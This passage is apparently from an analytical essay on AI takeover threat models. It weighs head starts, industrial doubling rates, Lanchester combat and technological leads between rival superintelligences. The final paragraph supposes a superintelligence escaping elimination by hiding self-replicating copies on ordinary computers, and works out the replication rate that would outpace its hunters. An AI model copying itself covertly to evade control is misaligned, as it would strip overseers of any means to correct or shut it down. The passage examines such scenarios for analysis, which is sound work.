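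A faster mind may also be unable to make up for a late start. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the example of StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. The essay argues that a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late would probably lose consistently to great human players, because thinking 100 times faster doesn't make its side of the game run 100 times faster. This is a guess, not an experimental result, and the 30-second figure might be wrong.

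The essay goes further and concludes that no lone superintelligence could conquer the world, since it couldn't even predict next week's weather. A commenter makes the good point that a plan that works in any weather doesn't require a forecast. The argument about resources is more relevant to two superintelligences that are about equally clever, because the one with more factories would then have the advantage.

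A head start matters more when the agents grow faster. A one-year lead makes the leader's industry 4,096 times as large as its rival's if each agent's industry doubles every month, but only twice as large if it doubles every year. With monthly doubling, the eight-hour lead that Turchin and Denkenberger calculated would make the leader's industry less than 1% larger. That lead could still be decisive if the leader's software improved enormously within those eight hours.

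B can catch up by growing faster, but this may take a long time. Say A's industry doubles every 12 months, while B starts a year later and doubles every 11 months. B catches up 12 years after A started. A could attack during that time, and would have a reason to if it foresaw B overtaking it.

### What if one side is far ahead?

A large enough technological lead could make all these delays irrelevant. Suppose A and B each have 100 units in Lanchester's model, but A's units are 100 times as effective and each destroy 10 enemy units per day. A destroys B's forces in about two and a half hours and loses less than one unit. If A can also disable B's factories through a cyberattack, it doesn't have to wait for an army to reach them.

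Long calculations and long battles are mostly a problem for agents that are closely matched. Wars between unequal sides can be very short. In 1896, British forces defeated the Sultan of Zanzibar in about 40 minutes. The obvious mismatch kept the war short but didn't prevent it, because the Sultan had rejected an ultimatum. An uneven contest is also much easier to forecast than an even one, so a rational weaker side is more likely to give in.

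Still, a stronger side can't quickly destroy an opponent it can't find. The United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in about two months in 2001, but the Taliban kept fighting and took the country back in 2021. A superintelligence might be even harder to eliminate, because it could hide copies of itself on ordinary computers. Suppose it has 1,000 hidden copies, and its opponent finds and destroys 10% of the remaining ones each month. Getting down to the last copy would take about five and a half years. If the hidden copies could also multiply, at a rate of more than about 11% a month, the opponent would never find them all.
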